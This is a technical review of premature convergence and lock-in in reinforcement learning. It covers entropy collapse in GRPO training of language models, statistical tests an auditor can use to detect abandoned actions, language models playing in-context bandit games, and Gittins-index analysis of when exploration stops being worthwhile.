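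Reward budgeting raised Qwen3-8B's average score on five benchmarks from 59.9% to 66.5% with GRPO. It also improved the average for five other algorithms, and for all six on a smaller Llama model. Entropy was generally lower with budgeting, even though accuracy was higher. The model and training data were the same, so these results are fairly direct evidence that the original plateaus were premature. The size of the effect is less certain, because a 10-point gain on AIME24, a 30-problem maths test, means only three more problems solved.

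The method doesn't help with answers that the model never samples. It skips groups in which every answer is wrong, as GRPO in effect does.

### A logged collapse and four attempts to prevent it

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes his attempts to train a 4-billion-parameter search agent on a small budget. In the first run, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. If every token were a choice between two options, the probability of the less likely one would have fallen from about 4.6% to 1.3%. The answers within each group became more alike, so their rewards differed less and learning stalled.

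In the second and third versions, Verma added an entropy bonus. A small bonus did not stop the decline, and a large one pushed the agent into incoherent text. He argues that no constant coefficient can work, because the pressure on entropy changes during training. But a constant bonus helped in the Skywork runs, so his conclusion is better read as a finding about his agent.

The fourth version used Clip-Higher, which only delayed the collapse. The fifth added Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues that finds the tokens contributing most to the covariance and excludes some of them from the update. Verma excluded about 2 tokens in 10,000. Entropy oscillated with decreasing amplitude, then drifted from about 0.73 to 0.64. That is several times the first run's starting entropy, so Clip-Cov did more than preserve it.

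The fifth version remained the best of its family when Verma retested it on 500 questions per dataset. Its average accuracy was 30.8% in one evaluation and about 23.1% in a later one, a difference he doesn't explain. His earlier tests used about 36 questions, so their margin of error was 16 points either way. The runs are a useful detailed case, but they can't show how well Clip-Cov works in general. In the comparison by Jia and colleagues, Clip-Cov averaged 58.0% on Qwen3-8B, against 61.9% for DAPO, the algorithm it modifies.

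Verma also found that falling entropy can accompany improvement. As the fifth version's entropy drifted down between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on one set of simple factual questions and 5.6 points on another.

### Rolling back after a collapse

Losing exploration costs more in long tasks, where a better strategy may require several unusual choices in a row. Tai and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and inspects images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per attempt. Entropy dropped sharply during training, and the agent increasingly repeated a narrow set of research steps while its reward levelled off. They responded with what they call an entropy-triggered rescue, which works as follows:

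1. The system tracks moving averages of the entropy and of the score for correct answers.
2. It reports a collapse if the entropy has fallen by more than a set amount while the score has barely changed, for several checks in a row.
3. It restores the model and the optimiser's internal state from a checkpoint saved before the collapse.
4. Training resumes with an entropy coefficient of 0.005 and a learning rate lowered from 0.000002 to 0.0000015.

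Requiring both signs avoids treating every fall in entropy as a failure. In the reported run, training restarted from step 20 and continued to step 25. Entropy eventually recovered, and the resumed run scored 42.3% on a validation test, higher than the original continuation.

This suggests that the first plateau was premature, but the evidence is one resumed run in which both the entropy coefficient and the learning rate changed. A control run from step 20 with the old settings would show how much of the gain came from a second attempt alone. The 42.3% score also comes from a test that allowed 75 rounds of tool use. In the final comparison with other agents, which allowed 50 rounds, the score was 35.7%.

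Rolling a stalled run back to an earlier checkpoint can save money when data are expensive. From step 6 onwards, generating the attempts for one step took 25 minutes on average, so a stalled run quickly uses a lot of computing time. The rollback discards the steps after the checkpoint but keeps the skills learned before it.

### When entropy rises again

In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained agents with GRPO and a related algorithm on simulated household tasks and online shopping. Entropy fell at first, rose sharply, and then alternated between falls and rises. *ENVS* states that policy-gradient training on a model's own samples can't increase entropy without an explicit bonus, but these experiments contradict that as a general rule.

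In the first phase, the agents learned the required action format, which concentrated the policy on valid attempts. Successful and failed attempts then had very similar internal representations. When training lowered the probability of a failed attempt, it also lowered the probability of similar successful ones.

Li and colleagues express this as a formula for the average change in the log-probabilities of a group's attempts, which is proportional to

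Σ Aⱼcⱼ

where Aⱼ is attempt j's advantage and cⱼ measures how closely its gradient matches those of the group as a whole. Suppose a success has A = 1 and c = 0.2, while a failure has A = −1 and c = 0.5. The sum is −0.3, so the group's average log-probability falls. If the attempts that lose probability are the likely ones, the policy spreads out and entropy rises. The agent then makes more varied attempts, which interfere with each other less, so training can concentrate on the successful ones until the cycle starts again.

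This variety does not necessarily help. When entropy rose, agents repeated sentences and selected product attributes that didn't appear on the page. If such an attempt still succeeded, training reinforced these habits along with the rest of the attempt, and they often remained after entropy had fallen. Where the reward ignores repeated sentences, however, repetition doesn't lower the agent's reward, so its persistence is not lock-in.

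In a more serious case, a small Llama model's reward on the shopping task dropped to zero. Once every attempt in every group fails, GRPO's advantages are all zero, so comparing attempts can't help the model recover. Li and colleagues added a training term, SEAL, that makes the representations of successful and failed attempts easier to tell apart. With SEAL, the same model succeeded on 79.7% of shopping tasks. The gain on a larger Qwen model was only about 3 points.

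### Low entropy and premature convergence

A policy with low entropy may already be the best one available. To show premature convergence, an experiment has to get a better result from the same system. The reward-budgeting comparison does this, and the resumed research agent does so less conclusively. Verma's first run, taken alone, shows only low entropy and stalled learning.

Low entropy at the start of training can be a warning sign. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compared models given different amounts of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, before training with GRPO.

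| Fine-tuning before GRPO | Entropy during GRPO | Pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 epochs | 0.078 at step 10, 0.049 at step 400 | 0.748 at step 50, 0.824 at step 250 |
| 5.8 epochs | falls from 0.018 to 0.004 | 0.527 at step 50, 0.176 at step 200 |

Over the same 150 steps, the heavily tuned model's single-attempt success rate fell from 8.5% to 2.0%. If every problem had the average success rate, the share of groups of eight attempts with at least one correct answer would drop from 51% to 15%. The paper describes a cycle in which low entropy removes the training signal, while leftover momentum in the optimiser and the steady shrinking of weights further damage the model.

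This pattern fits lock-in, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because heavy fine-tuning may have harmed the model in other ways, such as by reducing its plasticity. A direct test would be to insert correct answers into the collapsed model's groups and check whether it recovers.

### Does training narrow what a model can solve?

Yue and colleagues (2025) argued that RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts.

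An example with two problems shows how this can happen. The original model solves each with probability 0.05. After training, it solves the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.001. Its average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@128 falls from 99.9% to 56%. Further training with GRPO will rarely help with the second problem, because 98.4% of groups of 16 sampled answers contain no correct answer to it.

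A team at NVIDIA reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, kept it close to a reference model, and periodically reset that reference. The trained model outperformed the original at many values of k and solved some problems that the original had failed to solve in every attempt.

The two results partly depend on what counts as a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a 98.7% chance of failing 128 attempts in a row. If training raises its success rate to 10%, some observers may call this a new ability, while others may say that training strengthened an old one. Training on easier problems might also raise a low success rate step by step, which would favour longer and broader training runs.

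Evidence from 2026 leans towards narrowing in ordinary runs, though the effect is often small. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, accept the finding by Yue and colleagues and try to improve the model before RLVR begins. They fine-tune it on correct solutions that a stronger model produced but that it would rarely produce itself. The full version of their method also penalises wrong answers that the model is confident in. The table gives averages over six maths tests, with k = 128 for five and k = 64 for the other.

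| Model and fine-tuning | Pass@1 before and after RLVR | Pass@k before and after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ordinary | 20.2 → 22.7 | 64.0 → 62.9 |
| 1.5B, solutions the model finds likely | 18.1 → 19.4 | 59.1 → 59.5 |
| 1.5B, solutions the model finds unlikely | 26.2 → 28.4 | 69.0 → 68.2 |
| 1.5B, full version | 25.6 → 29.0 | 69.4 → 68.8 |
| 7B, solutions the model finds likely | 30.4 → 33.5 | 69.8 → 66.4 |

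Pass@1 rose in all five cases, and pass@k fell in four. The falls on the smaller model amount to only one or two problems on a 30-problem test. The choice of fine-tuning data made a larger difference, and most of its benefit remained after RLVR. This is consistent with missing data limiting the model, because the stronger model's solutions supply successes that the model being trained would rarely find by sampling.

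The lightly tuned model in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* improved its pass@10 during GRPO, so narrowing isn't inevitable. But this result doesn't test the claim by Yue and colleagues, which concerns values of k much larger than 10.

### Exploration in learning from preferences

Language models also learn from pairs of responses in which a person or another model has chosen the better one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, note that DPO relies on fixed pairs and doesn't adapt as the model changes. If no pair contains a good kind of response, more training on the same pairs provides no direct evidence about it.

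Online versions draw new pairs from the current model, so what they learn depends on which responses the model already tends to produce. Suppose there are two possible responses, and the better one has a reward 1 higher but a probability of only 0.0001 under the reference model. With β at 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the better response's odds by e²⁰ and so gives it more than 99.99% of the time. But a learner that starts from the reference model and draws two responses at a time needs about 5,000 pairs, on average, to draw the better response once.

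Finding the better response can take much longer. The ideal policy prefers that response as long as its initial probability is above about e^(−1/β), or 2 in a billion in this example. A weaker penalty for leaving the reference model therefore makes the ideal policy prefer rarer responses, but doesn't help the learner find them sooner.

Xie and colleagues (2024) proved in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that online DPO, which relies on passive sampling, can fail in this way even with only two responses. The proof doesn't measure how often this happens with real preference data. Their method adds a term that lowers the probability of responses drawn from the reference model, which shifts the policy towards less familiar ones. Under assumptions about the task, it learns a nearly optimal policy even if the initial model rarely produces good responses.

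### Errors in a deployed model

Developers usually freeze a model's weights when they deploy it, so any error in its probabilities remains until the next training run. If a better answer has probability 0.001 and a million users ask the same question, about 1,000 of them will receive it. These successes won't make the answer more likely for later users unless the developer trains on them. If the next run starts from the same weights and relies on new groups of 16 sampled answers, the better answer will again be missing from 98.4% of the groups.

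## Whether lock-in can be detected

When a language model never samples a better answer, its training log contains no evidence that the answer exists. Likewise, when any learner is wrong about an action it has stopped taking, its log contains no evidence of the mistake. This limits what an auditor can learn from the log alone.

Suppose the problem has a decoy, a false environment in which the learner's current policy is the best one and produces the same data as in the true environment. Every possible log then has the same probability in both environments, so any test based on the log raises an alarm equally often in both. If an auditor limits false alarms to 5% where the policy is optimal, the test detects the mistake at most 5% of the time where it isn't, however long the log or sophisticated the statistic. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues,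 2024) makes the same point about language models that play bandit games. A model that has dropped the best arm can't recover by playing longer, because it gets no data showing that the arm is best.

A small amount of remaining exploration makes lock-in only slightly easier to detect. With two arms and epsilon set to 1/t, a learner randomly tries the non-greedy arm an average of 4.9 times in its first 10,000 steps. Suppose an auditor uses those tries to decide whether the arm's mean reward is 0.6 or 0.5. Pinsker's inequality, which limits how well any test can separate two distributions, implies that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the 0.6 arm at most about 27% of the time.

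To do better, the auditor needs information that the current policy doesn't produce. It can come from new trials of the neglected actions, data the learner gathered while it still explored, other runs of the same system, or outside knowledge such as the highest score anyone has reached on the task. The early data are the easiest to get, but they may be what misled the learner. In a task with several steps, they may also understate an action's value, because they show its results from before the learner knew how to follow it up.

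### What fresh trials cost

Suppose the greedy arm is known to pay off with probability 0.5, and a neglected arm actually pays off with probability 0.6. The auditor wants a 5% chance of a false alarm if the neglected arm is no better, and an 80% chance of detecting that it is. The usual formula for the number of trials is

n = [(1.645 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.842 · √(0.6 · 0.4)) / 0.1]²

which gives 153. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%.

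With two arms and epsilon at 0.01, the learner tries the neglected arm in 0.5% of steps, so it needs about 30,600 steps to try that arm 153 times. Detecting a smaller gap between the arms' average rewards takes far more steps.

| Neglected arm's true average | Trials needed | Steps at epsilon = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 153 | 30,600 |
| 0.55 | 617 | 123,400 |
| 0.51 | 15,455 | 3.1 million |

If epsilon is 1/t instead, the expected number of tries between step t and step T is half the natural logarithm of T/t. Collecting 153 more tries would require training to run e³⁰⁶ (about 10¹³³) times as long as it already has.

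Forcing the trials takes only 153 steps. If the neglected arm's average reward is 0.4, the agent loses about 15 points of reward by trying it. The number of trials needed rises with the number of alternatives, though. In an Atari game with 18 joystick actions, an auditor who tests each of the 17 neglected ones at the 5% level has a 58% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming that the tests are independent and none of the actions is better. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5% takes about 320 trials per action, or 5,400 altogether, to test only one state.

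### How much evidence justifies stopping

Best-arm identification is the study of how many trials a learner needs to identify the best arm with a given confidence. In *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, Garivier and Kaufmann (2016) proved a lower bound on the expected number of trials and gave an algorithm, Track-and-Stop, that approaches it as the permitted error rate shrinks. For two arms that pay off with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and a permitted error rate of 5%, the bound is about 520 trials across both arms.

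Testing one neglected arm against a known average is easier. A similar argument gives a minimum of about 132 trials on average with 5% false positive and false negative rates. A test with a fixed number of trials needs 266 because it cannot stop early when the evidence is clear.

Track-and-Stop stops sampling when the data are sufficiently more likely under the best-fitting model than under any model in which a different arm is best. For a 5% error rate, the ratio of the two likelihoods must be at least 20. The learner described earlier tried the better arm once, got no reward, and then pulled the worse arm thousands of times. That single failure has probability 1 if the better arm never gives a reward and 0.5 if it is as good as the other arm, so the ratio is about 2. Track-and-Stop would have kept sampling, whereas a decay schedule ends exploration at a preset time regardless of the ratio.

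An auditor can calculate this ratio from the log of any bandit learner. A low ratio shows that the learner stopped exploring too early to justify its choice, but the choice may still be right. Many learners whose exploration decays quickly would have a low ratio even though they ended up on the best arm.

### Why logged averages mislead

Calculating such a ratio is safer than comparing the average rewards in the log, because those averages are biased. Nie and colleagues (2018) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias and How to Correct for It* that the downward bias Denrell described arises under fairly natural conditions whenever good results lead to more samples. The bias affects an auditor's comparison of the neglected actions with the others, since the learner has sampled the neglected actions least.

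A small example shows the bias and the usual correction. A learner tries an arm that pays 1 with probability 0.6. If it gets 1, it tries the arm again. If it gets 0, it tries again only with probability e. When e is zero, the expected average in the log is

0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.48

although every reward is a fair draw with mean 0.6.

Inverse probability weighting corrects this by dividing each reward by the probability with which the learner chose the action. In the example, the auditor takes the second trial, counts it as zero if it didn't happen, and divides the reward by e if it followed a failure. The expected result is

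0.4 × e × (0.6/e) + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.6

so the bias disappears for any e above zero. But the variance of this estimate is 0.24/e, compared with 0.24 for an ordinary trial. At e = 0.01, the auditor therefore needs 100 times as many logged runs for the same precision.

At e = 0, there is no second trial after a failure, so there is nothing to reweight. The formula then has an expected value of 0.36, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected average. No choice of weights can fix this. Sampling from a language model with a top-p limit creates the same gap by design, because it gives every excluded token a probability of exactly zero.

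Other corrections have the same problem. An auditor can hold back half the data so that it never influences the learner's choices, which removes the bias from the held-back averages, but an abandoned action adds no new data to either half. Nie and colleagues adjust for how earlier results influenced what the learner sampled next, but their method also needs samples. A model's predictions can replace the missing data, but the answer then depends on the model, which may be a decoy.

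All of this assumes that the log records the probability of each choice. Designers who want to audit a learner later should store those probabilities, along with the early exploratory data that a replay buffer would eventually discard.

### What repeated runs show

Most developers judge a run by signs that take fewer resources to collect than forced trials. The most informative sign is a difference in returns between random seeds. If two runs of the same system end with clearly different returns on the same task, the worse one has converged prematurely, since the better one shows that the system can achieve a higher return. The auditor still has to rule out evaluation noise, and can't tell from the difference alone whether the worse run lacks data or has failed to learn from the data it has.

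Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence. If each run has an independent 20% chance of locking in, there is about an 11% chance that all ten runs escape and the developer sees no warning. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. All ten runs can also lock in to the same mistake if the task itself makes that mistake likely.

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a browser tool for teaching Q-learning, trains an agent on a 5-by-5 grid with a goal worth +10, two pits, and a penalty of 0.1 per step. When Jueng changed the reward for falling into a pit from −10 to +5, the agent learned to walk into a pit in all ten runs, and every training episode ended in one.

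The agent's behaviour was suboptimal under the reward it had been given, which can be checked because the grid is small enough to solve exactly. With a discount of 0.95, the nearest pit is four steps away and worth about 4.0 from the start, while the goal is eight steps away and worth 6.38. The pits were closer and ended the episode, which kept the agent from finding the goal. Without the exact solution, an observer could easily conclude that the agent was exploiting a badly chosen reward, as Jueng admits to having done at first.

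When Jueng raised the pit reward to +20, the agent again walked into a pit in all ten runs. This time doing so was optimal, because the pit had become worth 16.86. Walking into a pit becomes optimal at a pit reward of about 7.77. The behaviour looks the same on either side of that value, and only the exact solution shows whether the cause is a failure to explore or a wrongly chosen reward.

Epsilon stayed at 0.3 throughout the 600 episodes, so the agent kept exploring, and a much longer run would eventually have corrected its values. Distance, rather than decaying exploration, caused this temporary lock-in.

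Comparing a learned policy with the exact solution state by state can also raise false alarms. Jueng counts any optimal action as correct, since several may be equally good, but with the original rewards and 50,000 episodes, the learned policy still disagreed with the exact solution in 1.5% of states on average. The agent rarely entered these states, which were far from the start, so the errors hardly affected its return. Comparing the value of the whole policy from the starting state avoids this problem.

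### Policies that stop changing

Low entropy combined with flat reward triggered the rollback of the research agent described earlier. This combination can justify a closer look, but it does not establish lock-in, because a learner that has found the best policy shows it too.

For value-based learners, some researchers calculate entropy by applying softmax to the value estimates. The result depends on the units of the reward. Two actions with estimates of 1 and 0 give an entropy of 0.58, but if the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the entropy drops to 0.0005 even though the learner has no new data.

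A related sign of lock-in is that the greedy policy stops changing. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) tested this sign in *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, using a problem with a known, nearly optimal policy. They trained a variant of the deep Q-network to tune a genetic algorithm as the algorithm searched for a hidden string of n bits. The network set the number of candidate solutions to try in each round, and its reward was the improvement minus the number of evaluations used. Every 2,000 training steps, they counted the states in which the greedy action had changed.

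For strings of 100 bits, this count stayed near zero from the beginning, and the network got stuck on policies that chose the smallest number almost everywhere, so the sign appeared to work in this case. When Nguyen and colleagues divided the reward by n, the count started high and then fell, as one would hope, but the runs still deteriorated and stagnated. This can happen because a changing policy can move from one poor choice to another.

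Evaluating policies throughout the run also revealed the deterioration. With the scaled reward, 29% of the policies evaluated over the whole run came close to the benchmark, but only 9% of those evaluated in the last quarter did. The network had found better policies earlier and lost them. A saved checkpoint that beats the final policy is strong evidence of premature convergence, and checking for one requires only disk space and some evaluation runs.

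Nguyen and colleagues attribute the failure to insufficient exploration, but their results leave room for doubt. Epsilon was a constant 0.2, and raising it as far as 0.5 didn't solve the problem. Even at 0.2, random exploration picked each of the seven possible choices in about 3% of all decisions. The network therefore had data on every choice, and may have failed to learn from it.

### When the best episodes beat the policy

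In *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Berseth (2025) proposes a measure to distinguish poor exploration from failure to learn from good experience. It compares the learned policy's average return with that of the best experience the agent has generated, usually the top 5% of its episodes. If the gap is large, the agent has found good behaviour but hasn't learned to repeat it. If the gap is small and the task remains unsolved, poor exploration is the more likely cause.

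To combine results from different tasks, Berseth divides the gap by the distance between the best experience and the untrained policy:

(best experience − learned policy) / (best experience − initial policy)

On five Atari games, this gap was about 0.68 for DQN and PPO, so the agents had achieved roughly a third of the improvement that their best episodes showed was possible. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states raised returns but also widened the gap. The experiments used four seeds per setting.

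The measure overstates the problem when returns are noisy. If returns are normally distributed, the top 5% average about two standard deviations above the mean, so even an optimal policy has a gap. Berseth therefore also examined deterministic games, where the agent can replay its best single episode move by move, and found large gaps there too. Exploration can also cause part of the gap. In a simplified version of Breakout, random moves took the DQN agent off good paths, and without them the policy's returns came close to those of its best experience.

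Lock-in can occur with no gap between the value of the agent's best experience and that of its learned policy. In Saravanan and Salla's two-room example, the agent only ever enters the worse room, so the two values are equal. An agent that has solved its task completely also has no gap, as nearly happened on an easy simulated running task in Berseth's experiments. Interpreting a small gap therefore requires outside knowledge of what a good score would be, but a large gap is useful evidence that too little exploration isn't the main problem.

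### Suffix failures in language models

Lock-in is much easier to measure if the experimenter knows which arm is best. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say a run has a suffix failure at round t if the player never chooses the best arm from round t to the end. The suffix failure frequency is the share of runs with such a failure.

They used it on language models that played bandit games entirely within their prompts. The models' weights stayed fixed, so they could learn only from the list of earlier choices and rewards shown before each decision. The main test ran for 100 rounds and had five arms, one of which gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4 (ten runs per prompt) and for standard algorithms (1,000 runs each). Reward is the median over runs, scaled so that always pulling the best arm would average 1 and always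 pulling an inferior arm would average 0.

| Player | Suffix failures in the second half | Median reward | Rounds in which it chose the arm with the highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 0.55 | 76% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.47 | 62% |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.40 | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.63 | 52% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with averages supplied | 60% | 0.60 | 99% |
| GPT-4, asked for probabilities instead of one arm | 0% | 0.33 | 45% |
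| GPT-4, best prompt | 0% | 0.47 | 69% |

(Thompson sampling draws a plausible average for each arm from what it has learned so far and picks the arm with the highest draw.)

Reward alone would have given the wrong ranking. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had a higher median reward than UCB, even though it never chose the best arm in the second half of five of its ten runs. Many of the other runs settled on the best arm almost immediately, so they lost little reward to exploring and kept the median high. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the game to 500 rounds, more than 60% of 20 runs failed and the reward fell well below that of the standard algorithms.

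An agent can avoid suffix failures and still play badly. When GPT-4 returned probabilities, it never abandoned the best arm, because it kept choosing all five at similar rates. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore also track how often a player picks its least-used arm. The only prompt that passed both checks combined a hint to explore, each arm's average and a request for step-by-step reasoning. In a longer test of 40 runs, its failure frequency was 3%, compared with 12% when the model was given the raw history instead of the averages.

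A suffix failure need not be permanent. With five arms and epsilon at 0.1, an epsilon-greedy learner that wrongly prefers another arm tries the best one in 2% of rounds, so it has a 36% chance of missing it for 50 rounds in a row. The cause may also differ between players. When GPT-4 was given each arm's average reward, it chose the arm with the highest average 99% of the time, so its failures closely resemble those of a greedy learner. With the basic prompt, it chose that arm only about half the time, which suggests that it was also misreading its data or following some other habit.

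These tests used models from 2023, but newer studies report similar behaviour. According to *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models often commit early to inferior arms when the prompt doesn't tell them to explore. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language-model agents repeatedly delegated a task to one of two peers, over 30 runs of 50 rounds. After a few rounds, they tended to choose the same peer nearly every time, and it was often the worse one. *DORA Explorer* (2026) includes suffix failure frequency among its standard measures, alongside reward and regret.

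Training a model to play bandits can improve its average performance while making these failures more common. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models on 50-round games, using imitation and reinforcement learning. The trained models had lower regret than the originals and came close to UCB and Thompson sampling, but they were more prone to abandoning the best arm early. Some models trained to imitate UCB outperformed it by exploring less.

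A calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a careful agent explores for 20 rounds, losing 0.2 points in each, and never locks in to a worse arm. Its total loss is 4 points. A hasty agent explores for only 5 rounds, at the same loss per round, and then in 10% of runs locks in to an arm that is worse by 0.2 points per round. It loses 1.9 points on average over 50 rounds and 6.9 over 300. The hasty agent looks better in any test shorter than about 155 rounds.

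The wording of a task can also cause the failure without unlucky rewards. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice of three arms that paid exactly 75, 50 and 25, and varied the arms' names. With random strings as names, Qwen3-32B lost 16% of what it would have lost by always choosing the worst arm. When the best arm was called "Lowest" and the worst "Highest", it lost 79%. OLMo-3.1-32B, choosing clothes to recommend under the same misleading labels, picked the worst arm every time, a loss of 100%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was much less affected by these labels, losing 27% in the plain bandit game and 22% with the clothes.

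An auditor therefore can't rely on repeating a test with new random seeds if every repetition gives the arms the same names. Austin and colleagues found the bias by swapping the names while keeping the rewards the same. They also forced the models to choose the attractively named arm first and varied its reward. The models were more likely to switch after a negative reward. Forcing them to try the unattractively named arm would be closer to a test for lock-in, because it would supply the data they lack about that arm.

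Outside bandits, researchers usually have to judge failures by reading them. *OdysseyArena* (2026), a set of long tasks in which agents must work out hidden rules, manually analyses 47 failed attempts by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It attributes 38 of them partly to limited exploration, with agents settling on inferior strategies instead of testing hypotheses, and 27 partly to memory problems. Many attempts had more than one cause. Because the sample contains only failures and nobody forced the agents to try the alternatives, the analysis doesn't show how often lock-in occurs or how many attempts would have succeeded with more exploration.

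### A branching test

The most direct test puts the definition of lock-in into practice by giving the learner the missing data and watching what it does with them:

1. Save a complete checkpoint of the stalled run, including the network's weights, the optimiser's state, the replay buffer and the exploration settings.
2. Start two copies from it. In one, force the neglected actions for a fixed number of trials. In the other, let the policy act as usual for the same number of trials.
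3. Train both copies in the same way on what they collect. After each forced action, let the learner practise what comes next, because a good action can look bad until the learner knows how to follow it up.
4. End the forcing, return both copies to the original exploration settings and continue training.
5. Compare their returns on new episodes that neither copy has trained on.

If neither copy improves, a researcher can train a fresh network on the forced copy's data, as Nikishin and colleagues did in their study of the primacy bias.

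| Copy with forced actions | Ordinary copy | Fresh network on the forced data | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| improves and stays better | stays flat | not needed | lock-in |
| improves | improves equally | not needed | slow training |
| stays flat | stays flat | improves | the old network has stopped learning |
| stays flat | stays flat | stays flat | the forced actions are no better, or the practice was too short |

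The ordinary copy is needed for comparison because restarting a run can improve the agent's behaviour by itself. If the learning rate has decayed almost to zero, the forced copy can't learn from what it tries, and the test will miss the lock-in. Raising the rate by the same amount in both copies fixes this and ensures that the change in rate can't explain a difference between them.

The auditor usually needs more than one pair of copies. If forcing raises the return by an average of 5 points, with a standard deviation of 10 across pairs, the auditor needs about 25 pairs to meet the same 5% and 80% error standards as before. With a shared network, the forced trials may also have to make up a large part of the training data, as in the three-feature example.

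The auditor's hardest choice is which actions to force the agent to take. A task with 20 steps and two actions per step has about a million possible sequences, too many to try one by one. Sensible candidates include the choices of a more successful run, the policy of an earlier checkpoint, the agent's own best episodes and demonstrations by people. If the auditor tries many candidates and keeps the one with the best result, luck will have inflated that result, so the chosen candidate needs a second test on new data.

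With several learners, such as the competing sellers, the outcome also depends on whether the auditor forces one or all of them to try other actions. The procedure also assumes that mistakes do little harm. In a simulator, a forced trial uses only computing time, but on a hospital ward or a power grid it could do harm, so the auditor may have to rely on early data and other runs instead.

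## What continued exploration costs, and how lock-in is prevented or undone

An auditor's forced trials sacrifice some reward, and so does the exploration that would make them unnecessary. Sometimes another trial would sacrifice more than the agent can expect to gain from it. Stopping at that point is a sound decision, even though the agent may have settled on the wrong action.

### When another trial is not worth its cost

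Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. According to the summary by Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, if the seller chooses from a finite set of prices and discounts future profits, even the best possible policy may never reveal the true demand. The seller may therefore charge an inferior price forever.

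A simplified model shows the arithmetic. In Fishman and Gandal (1992), in *Experimentation in a Duopoly*, every customer will pay either a low price or a high one, and a single attempt at the high price reveals which. Let the prices be 10 and 15, and let q be the seller's probability that customers would pay 15. Trying 15 earns 15q on average in that period, where charging 10 would earn a certain 10. If the attempt succeeds, the seller earns 5 more in every later period. With a discount of δ per period and no end date, the attempt is worthwhile only if

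q > 10(1 − δ) / (15 − 10δ)

At a discount of 0.9, the threshold is about 17%. For a seller that puts the chance at 10%, exploring would lose 8.5 now for an expected gain of 0.5 per later period, which is worth 4.5 today, so it keeps charging 10. If its beliefs are well calibrated, it is wrong in one such market in ten, where it loses 5 per period for good. The threshold drops to 2% at a discount of 0.99 and to 0.2% at 0.999, but it never reaches zero.

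Competition can raise the value of q above which a seller experiments. In the original version, with two periods and no discounting, a monopolist facing these prices experiments if q is above 50%. Fishman and Gandal show that neither of two competing sellers experiments when q is below 67%. This result relies on the strong assumption that a seller with fewer customers than its rival in the first period loses all of them in the second.

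Most trials are noisier than this, so the learner has to decide after each one whether to continue. It can decide using the arm's Gittins index. This is the highest average reward per trial, with both rewards and trials discounted, that the learner can expect from the arm if it may stop at any time. When the alternative is a sure payoff, the best policy is to try the uncertain arm only while its index exceeds that payoff, as *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) explains.

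In *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015) calculated the index for an arm whose reward is 1 or 0, starting from a uniform prior over its success rate. They also calculated an undiscounted version for a limited number of remaining trials.

| Failures so far, no successes | No end date, discount 0.99 | 80 trials left | 40 trials left | 1 trial left |
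|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.870 | 0.856 | 0.811 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.701 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.567 | 0.546 | 0.488 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.470 | 0.450 | 0.396 | 0.200 |

An optimal learner with no end date, choosing between an uncertain arm and a sure reward of 0.5, abandons the arm if its first three trials fail. By then it expects the arm to yield 0.2 per trial, 0.3 less than the sure reward, and it estimates only a 6% chance that the arm succeeds more than half the time. But an arm with a true success rate of 0.6 fails its first three trials 6.4% of the time. The learner also abandons the arm after one success and five failures, which adds 1.8%. So at least 8% of these learners lock in to the sure reward even though the arm is better.

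A learner with 40 trials left gives up after two failures, while one with 80 left tries again. This supports the usual reason for exploring less as a run nears its end. But unlike a preset schedule, the index also depends on the evidence.

The optimality result holds only under narrow conditions. *The Gittins Index* (2025) notes that the arms must be independent, so that trying one reveals nothing about another. According to *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015), the proofs also require an unlimited horizon and a constant discount rate.

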